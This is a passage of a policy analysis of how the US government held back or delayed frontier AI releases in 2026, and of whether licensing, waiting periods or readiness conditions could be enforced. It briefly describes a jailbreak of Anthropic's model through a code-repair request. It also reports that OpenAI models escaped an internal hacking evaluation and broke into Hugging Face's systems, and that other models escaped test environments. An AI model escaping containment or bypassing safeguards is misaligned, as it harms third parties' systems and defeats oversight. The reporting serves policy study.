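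Castro reports that European officials were frustrated because developers had left them out of some testing arrangements. He thinks CAISI's collaboration with developers works better than the EU's reliance on obligations and penalties. Collaboration did give American testers earlier access, but developers can stop cooperating whenever they like, whereas the Commission can now require them to cooperate.

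### Would approval make release more political?

Castro objects to pre-approval mainly because he thinks technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. He asks how the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have gone if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's models. He also doubts that reviews would keep pace with development cycles of a few months, and points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

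He rejects the drug comparison because he sees AI models as information products, closer to software and publishing, and the United States has long refused to make publishers seek approval. This description is reasonable for a model that answers questions but less convincing for one that can carry out an attack itself.

Sexton replies that the government already has a veto and uses it without clear rules. In June, officials used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. They later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made Fable 5 safe. They issued no such order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. He argues that a standard process would be more predictable for developers and easier for the public to trust.

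Sexton and Castro both fear political favouritism, with good reason given the June episode. Sexton is right that Castro can't avoid favouritism simply by opposing a licence. But a licensing law would not remove the older powers unless it was written to do so. A president who disliked a developer could refuse it a licence, and might still use export controls if the regulator granted one. Sexton's argument works only if the law also limits those older powers, and he doesn't include such limits in his list of requirements.

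The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from a foreign rival. The clause would still be worth copying into a licensing bill, along with fixed criteria and a right to go to court.

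Castro proposes giving CAISI more money and repairing the insecure software that attackers already exploit. Most supporters of licensing would accept both. The two sides disagree about what should happen if a dangerous model is finished before the repairs are. Castro would let the developer decide whether to release it.

### Prospects after the November elections

All the bills still before Congress lapse in January, and the 2024 bill lapsed two years ago. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the act, had hoped for a committee vote in September with new language on containing models. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two committees on July 23.

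The new Democratic majorities have a reason to legislate, since 56% of voters in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The firm still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president can veto it. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, so Trump would probably resist a bill that created one.

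With the majorities Lau and colleagues reported, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate.

A licensing requirement would struggle to win enough support in Congress. The Ban Superintelligence Act is gaining support on the left, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to make pausing advanced AI development its top priority. But The News International doubts that moderates will join them. Other Democrats have narrower plans, such as Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

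Audits and emergency stops have a better chance of becoming law. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but that support may not last. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would let states keep stricter AI laws, expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would require an official's decision before a model's release.

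## Government control of release without a statute, June to December 2026

Congress passed none of these bills in 2026, but in June and July the US government interrupted or delayed the release of three frontier models. This episode came closer than any other to a trial of government-set timing.

| Model | Restricted | Instrument | Who went without | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12–30 | Export-licence letter | By law, foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | Commerce Department withdrew the requirement |
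| Claude Mythos 5 | June 12–26 for approved US organisations, June 30 for others | The same letter | Selected defenders | An exemption, then withdrawal |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26–July 8 | A request | Everyone except a small group of partners | Government clearance |

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

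According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Officials then learned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

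Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. One administration official came closer than any other to describing a readiness condition, telling Axios that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks.

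### How an export letter shut off a model for everyone

The US Commerce Department normally controls exports through a published list of items. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can bypass the list by sending a company a confidential "is-informed" letter, in which it tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to the legal site Just Security.

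To apply this tool, Commerce had to treat access to an online model as an export. It also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a bank in Toronto, a Canadian visiting Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter didn't cover. A company that checks its users' nationality could comply by blocking only foreigners. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), so it might be able to do this if it receives another letter.

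The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere.

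It is also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. Mayer Brown, another law firm, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

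Commerce's best reply is probably that users can copy a model through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

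Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping the review may be defensible for a decision about export law, but it would be a serious omission when deciding whether defenders are ready, because CISA and the agencies that oversee hospitals and water utilities know far more about defenders' readiness than Commerce does.

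### What the jailbreak showed

According to Anthropic, the technique was ordinary and consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It lists eight models for the exploit, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If that is right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models after Fable 5 was taken offline.

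Anthropic had an interest in this result. Mayer Brown cites press accounts of a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find zero-days and write working exploits. The government has not published evidence to settle the matter. However, Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic describes its view correctly, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the letter had implied were inadequate.

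### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter, on June 26, he let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, 2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

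For the next four days the arrangement resembled a staged release, with infrastructure defenders using the stronger model while the public waited. But those defenders were only regaining a kind of access that Anthropic had already offered before the order. For the previous two weeks, the order had kept Mythos 5 from the people who had been using it to find and repair flaws. Their work may have continued, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and they could presumably use the older Mythos Preview.

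On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). "Alignment" could refer to safety, politics or both.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which must include some repair work by defenders.

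Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and take part in the clearinghouse created under the June order. Its work with the clearinghouse could help get flaws repaired, but this was a promise about the future and played no part in the 18 days.

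With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort turns it into a real attack;
- how easily others can find it.

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, based on Anthropic's evidence. Such a scale might have prevented the June order, or at least forced officials to explain it. But it doesn't account for whether the likely targets have patched their systems, so a jailbreak would get the same score before and after hospitals fixed the flaws it exposed.

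### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release as "bad news".

No known legal order required the delay. OpenAI called it a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, but complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. Officials never explained their reasons in detail, although HSF Kramer links the request to security concerns that were still under evaluation. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which cites Axios.

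The partners had 12 days, in which they may have found and fixed flaws. Neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have reported any repairs, and OpenAI didn't present the clearance as depending on them. A 12-day preview can give a few organisations a first look at a model, but is far too short for a repair like the one to PHP.

### The August framework

The June 2 order called for a voluntary framework by the start of August, which was supposed to provide the repeatable process. In early July, officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times. At the end of July, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly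 approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official then said the agencies had met their deadline. The White House kept the framework's text private, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporters. Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers are asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor also cites a Politico report that cheaper models are exempt. This exemption could exclude cheaper models that are as capable as GPT-6.2 Sol.

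Semafor's commentator defends the secrecy. He argues that there is little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. That purpose is sensible, but a rural hospital benefits only if somebody passes on the findings and helps with the repairs.

The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published and that open-source developers had mostly not seen it. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began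 asking why.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned to supervising developers' conduct. On September 29 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The one-page text commits the companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

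Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. The controls cover cybersecurity and are supposed to stop models from hacking other systems. None of the four commitments sets a waiting period or requires a company to check whether anyone else is ready for its model.

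On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The group is supposed to consult critical infrastructure providers, among many others, and report within 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of that period to October 15, when the group adopted its charter, so the report would be due on February 12, 2027.

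The group also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of three subjects. The study could become the first official assessment of how exposed different sectors are. But the group didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

Since then, the group's leaders have focused on incidents. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems, and he is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). This is defensive work, though it came after the incident. Clayton also said he didn't want to hold developers back.

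Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the group, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. On November 4 he promised that within a week or two the government would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers (Bensinger 2026, *Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). The government does not appear to have published the list.

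The day after Michael's promise, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and liaise with Clayton's group. The tasks described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) concern misuse and law enforcement and don't include approving releases.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system in which officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, a power Congress never gave them. The administration replies that participation is voluntary, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

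The June 12 letter literally imposed a licence requirement, although it covered only one company's models and came three days after their release. Anthropic could lawfully have limited its service to Americans if it had been able to identify them. By contrast, OpenAI could apparently have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone without breaking any law.

But OpenAI's request was not voluntary in the ordinary sense, because officials might have backed it with an export ban. It came two weeks after an export order ended Anthropic's refusal to pause. The Center for American Progress treats that order as an implicit threat to every developer, and Michael has since made the threat explicit.

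The think tank goes a little too far when it says the administration is punishing companies for not complying. Anthropic had taken part in testing before the release, and the framework did not yet exist on June 12, so the company had nothing to opt out of. The official who spoke to Axios also gave the jailbreak as the reason for acting. Officials might have sent the letter even if Anthropic had never refused a request to pause.

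The charge also fits the summer better than the autumn, because the government does not appear to have held back another model after July 8. OpenAI itself chose the delays that became public, such as those to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody has said that officials influenced those decisions, but their influence would be hard to detect because the framework is private.

By December the government could stop releases, but developers lacked the protections that a licensing law would normally give them: a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Anthropic got an evening's notice and no reasons. It nevertheless said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress similarly accepts that presidents may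 need a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether such a power should exist than about whether this administration should hold it without a law.

### Whether any hold depended on readiness

No known hold depended on a sector's cyber readiness. The remark about hardening the national security apparatus comes closest, but it concerned the government's own defences, and the official gave no standard for judging when they were strong enough. HSF Kramer cite a Reuters report of June 24 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, so the worry may have been well founded. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he spoke of safeguards and alignment. Neither he nor Anthropic mentioned whether officials had repaired those systems, or whether hospitals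 or water utilities had repaired theirs.

The hold was also probably too short for much repair. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, including that the first patches appear on day 14, the average flaw would be patched on fewer than 1% of affected machines after 18 days. Anthropic needed about 18 days to train a better filter and reach an understanding with the government.

The August framework probably doesn't contain a readiness test, though one could exist that outsiders haven't seen. The reported details cover an assessment of the model but not the state of anyone's defences.

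## Can a government enforce a hold on release?

Courts apparently never ruled on the holds of summer 2026, but a permanent rule would face more resistance. Developers would challenge it in court, look for kinds of release it doesn't cover, and weigh its fines against the revenue from launching early. The table applies five tests of enforceability to each kind of condition.

| Test | Waiting period | Readiness condition | Licence |
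|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: do officials have the legal power? | Needs a new statute | Needs a new statute that covers operators as well as developers | Needs a new statute |
| Judicial review: would a court uphold it? | Probably, if Congress sets the number of days | Doubtful, unless "ready" has a measurable meaning and the hold has a limit | Possibly, with clear criteria and quick decisions |
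| Scope: does it reach the dangerous uses? | Misses internal use | Misses internal use | Can cover training and internal use if the statute does |
| Capacity: can officials do the work? | Yes for the wait itself; reviews need more testers | Not with anything like present budgets | Only with many more testers |
| Sanctions: does a violation cost enough? | Yes for hosted models, if daily fines are large | The same, but slow operators need penalties too | The same, and officials can revoke the licence |

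### Legal authority

In May, while the White House was considering mandatory reviews, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not order them under existing law. The most likely basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. It lets the president give defence contracts priority, pay companies to produce critical goods and collect information about American industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require tests of AI models. But Ball and Frazier think the power to collect information is meant for finding weak points in supply chains, so it is a poor basis for forcing a company to hand over a model.

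In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) add that the act exists to increase the supply of things the military needs, but a hold on release restricts supply. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it, so the argument remains untested.

Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss two other laws, one on emergency economic powers and one on communications. They don't discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later. They are probably right that the president can't make every developer join a review, but a government that wants to stop a particular model can try to use a law written for another purpose.

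A general rule therefore needs an act of Congress, and a precise one. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. A law that merely told the Commerce Department to "promote secure AI" would almost certainly be too vague. Congress would have to grant at least the power to:

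- demand access to a model, and to documents about it, before release;
- forbid release until the waiting period ends, the sectors qualify or the developer has a licence;
- define which models and which kinds of release the rule covers;
- fine developers that break it.

Congress would also have to choose an agency that can use these powers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards but can't enforce them.

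If a government makes release conditional on cyber readiness, it also needs powers over hospitals, utilities and other operators. Without those powers, an operator could block a model's release by refusing to let anyone inspect its systems.

Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary alternative in which developers would give CAISI two or three weeks with a new model, and CAISI would pass any warning to CISA. If CISA's director found that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, the agency could pay for vulnerability checks and repairs from an existing emergency fund. This would link testing to help for defenders without a new law. However, the director would have to predict a specific incident from a model that the public isn't using yet. Ball and Frazier think mass deployment of a strong hacking model would probably qualify, but the word "specific" makes that uncertain.

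### Surviving judicial review

The main constitutional objection is about free speech. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are official restrictions that block speech before it is published. Requiring a licence to publish is a standard example.

Whether a model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They think courts probably won't protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine rather than ideas that people exchange. If a court did treat a hold as a restraint on speech, the rule could still survive with four safeguards:

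- clear standards for approving or refusing a release;
- a prompt decision;
- a right to go to court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A statutory 30-day wait has a clear standard and a definite end. A licence conflicts with the rule on the burden of proof, because an applicant developer normally has to show that its model is safe. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the agency to defend any refusal in court. A prompt decision would be difficult under a readiness condition, because nobody knows when the last sector will qualify.

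Mark and Scher write that a government doesn't need these safeguards if its rule is content-neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on what anyone is communicating. They cite a 2002 Supreme Court decision about permits for events in Chicago's parks. The Court still required adequate standards to guide officials in that case, so a court could strike down a vague readiness condition whether or not it is content-neutral.

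A rule about hacking has a fairly good chance of counting as content-neutral because it concerns what a program does to other people's computers. According to Mark and Scher, courts have upheld restrictions on software for trading advice and for making untraceable guns because of what the software does. A cyber range fits this reasoning well because it tests whether a model can break into a network. A test of how often a model refuses forbidden requests is harder to defend because it evaluates text.

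Mark and Scher think approval rules are good policy, and both work for organisations concerned with AI risk. A developer's lawyers would read the same cases less favourably.

Agencies also have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts strike down decisions as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or its explanation contradicts the evidence. Suppose a law requires only that key sectors be "adequately prepared". The regulator declares banks ready with 80% of their machines patched, but holds the model back because hospitals have patched only 85% of theirs. The regulator may have a good reason for treating hospitals more strictly, but it would have to prove it, and the developer could dispute every figure. If Congress itself sets a 30-day wait, the agency makes no judgement about its length that the developer could dispute.

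Mark and Scher also consider the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of fair legal procedure, which binds the states; the Fifth Amendment puts a similar duty on the federal government. They see little danger here, though they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when. A plain 30-day wait lets the developer release the model on day 31, but under a readiness condition its right to release depends on what hospitals and utilities do. The developer can't make them move faster, and it may not be able to see the evidence that they aren't ready if the regulator keeps individual results confidential.

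Slow rulemaking could be as much of an obstacle as the courts. A significant new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and up to 90 days in a second review. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. This is about three times as long as the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

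An agency that wants to ask ten or more organisations the same questions may need separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 days with the final review. A readiness regulator would face this delay before it could send a questionnaire to water utilities. Congress can waive these procedures, and an agency can sometimes skip public comment for good cause. But a readiness standard would need frequent revision as models became capable of new kinds of attack, so without a waiver the delays would recur.

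### What counts as a release

In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to all its customers and relied on safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, notes that the government objected to Anthropic, the more cautious company. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies.

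If a law counted only public access as a release, Anthropic could have expanded access from about 50 partners to 120 without triggering it. Counting access by any outsider would make defenders wait as long as everyone else, which would defeat the purpose of a staged release. A law could avoid both problems by setting one date for vetted defenders and a later one for the public.

A developer could also get around a hold by selling the model through a partner from the first day. If a cloud company builds the model into its own product, people can use the model without becoming the developer's customers. The law should therefore treat the partner's launch as a release by the developer.

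Updates are harder to define. The American AI Security Act would require another review after a substantial modification, but the danger to the public can change even if the model doesn't. For example, OpenAI might relax a filter that frustrates programmers. If GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate for forbidden cyber requests then fell from 91.5% to 80%, the share that succeeded would rise from about one in twelve to one in five.

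Better tools can also make an old model more dangerous. Uren describes an experiment by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, who used a program to coordinate older models and rediscovered bugs that Mythos had found. A release rule would not have applied to those models, because they were already available. Uren concludes that a 90-day hold would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. But Provos is an expert, and novices may still gain much more from a new model. His experiment also concerned finding bugs, whereas Cloudflare saw building exploits as Mythos's main advantage.

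A better definition of release would cover any change by the developer that lets an outside group do substantially more hacking. This would include new weights, weaker filters and wider access. But only the developer would know about many of these changes, so officials would depend on its reports or need access to its records.

### The Hugging Face breach

No definition of release covers a model that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the attacker was OpenAI's GPT combined with a model that the company had not yet released. METR, a group that evaluates AI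 models, later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack.

A hold on release would not have prevented this. The model was unreleased, so it had no public users and OpenAI would not yet have needed a release licence. OpenAI could have run the evaluation whether or not any hospitals had been certified as ready.

Pre-release reviews also depend on evaluations of this kind. Testers have to let a model try to break into well-defended systems to find out whether it can. A longer review could therefore mean more dangerous testing, and a government laboratory could lose control of a model as OpenAI did.

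On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the administration to address this risk. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or otherwise behaved unexpectedly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That total covers many kinds of behaviour and is not a count of attacks.

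CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that the senators want federal standards for the places where developers train, test and internally use their models, including protection against agents that escape. If binding, these standards would protect outsiders before and during a hold. A licence that begins before training could require them, while a waiting period or readiness condition would need a separate rule to do so.

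### Testers and money

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, whereas Sexton gives $15 million. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, has about £66 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The head of its parent institute is filling in. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Since CAISI stopped publishing its safety reports, outsiders have had little way to tell how many models it tests or how thoroughly.

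In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Obernolte thinks the need is closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would require.

For a rough estimate of the work involved, suppose five developers each release a covered model every eleven weeks. That makes about 24 models a year, so with 30-day reviews about two would be under review at any time. If a tester costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 25 testers, or about 12 per model, and leaves nothing for computing. If every developer also released a monthly update that needed its own 30-day review, about seven reviews would be running at once, with fewer than four testers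 each.

A budget of $100 million looks like enough to review models on this scale but not to test whole sectors, because a readiness condition could require hundreds of teams for water utilities alone. Senate appropriators have proposed at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing at CISA, according to MeriTalk, but that money is for helping federal civilian agencies.

Hiring would be difficult even with a larger budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress that testers can easily earn more at private companies. He wants experts to join the government for limited terms. This could bring in people with recent experience, but a regulator also needs staff who stay long enough to compare one model with the next.

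CAISI can get some help from private companies. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI worked on with CAISI. They keep the data private so that developers can't train models on it. Cyber tests need more upkeep, because a test built on real flaws becomes less realistic once those flaws are patched.

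Testing is voluntary, so more money would not give CAISI a right to see the models. Private evaluators also need developers' permission. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September that his group had investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI controls which outsiders can test its unreleased models, and confidentiality agreements limit what those outsiders may publish. A legal right of access could therefore improve enforcement more than a modest increase in funding.

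Cantwell and Rounds want CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to become federal testing sites, and they want universities and qualified companies to test models too. The laboratories already have powerful computers and staff with security clearances, so this plan would probably be faster than expanding CAISI alone. On November 17 the senators again urged the White House to "take immediate action" on AI cyber threats, according to Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

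### Stop orders and fines

Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let developers choose their release dates, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident covered by the bill. DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

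Under Rep. Ted Lieu's bill, a company without a working kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to push it next year because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

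Officials can issue a stop order in response to an actual incident, so they don't have to predict whether hospitals are ready. The order also works quickly on a hosted model, as the June export-control letter showed. But if a company waited the full 15 days to report an incident, attackers would have two weeks to write exploits, and those exploits would keep working after the shutdown.

The bill might also miss new models. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if training used more than $100 million of computing and the system earned the company offering it at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, GPT-6 Astra could not have been covered when OpenAI released it in September 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. CISA would write the detailed rules on coverage but might not be able to change a revenue test set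 by Congress.

The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. A lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the models reached Hugging Face's servers, but the bill would still not cover the unreleased model.

To deter a developer from breaking a hold on release, a fine has to exceed what the developer would gain by launching early. Suppose launching 30 days early is worth $300 million. At the minimum of $100,000 a day in Senator Warner's bill, the developer would pay $3 million and still gain $297 million. At $20 million a day, it would pay $600 million and lose money. Officials would notice a public launch immediately, but violations inside a company are harder to detect. If officials discovered only one in twenty, a $20 million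 fine would deter about as much as a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed.

A stop order cannot recall published weights, because the developer it binds has no way to switch off copies running on other people's computers. A court could make a website delete the files, but that would only stop new downloads from that site. Daily fines also make little sense once the weights are out, because the developer can't end the violation by complying. Any penalty would have to be severe enough to prevent publication, like the prison sentences in the 2024 Senate bill.

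## Regulatory capture and political favour

The stronger a government's power to stop a release, the more valuable that power is to anyone who can influence its use. A developer gains if a rival's model stays on hold, and a president could threaten a hold to win concessions unrelated to cybersecurity.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an established industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because it would have to share the cash with every newcomer. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

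People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but he never used it in his article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). An essay in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed. His method was also weak, because he inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so one can nearly always use this method to conclude that a rule was made to serve some group.

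Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. They call regulation captured when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own. To show this, a critic needs:

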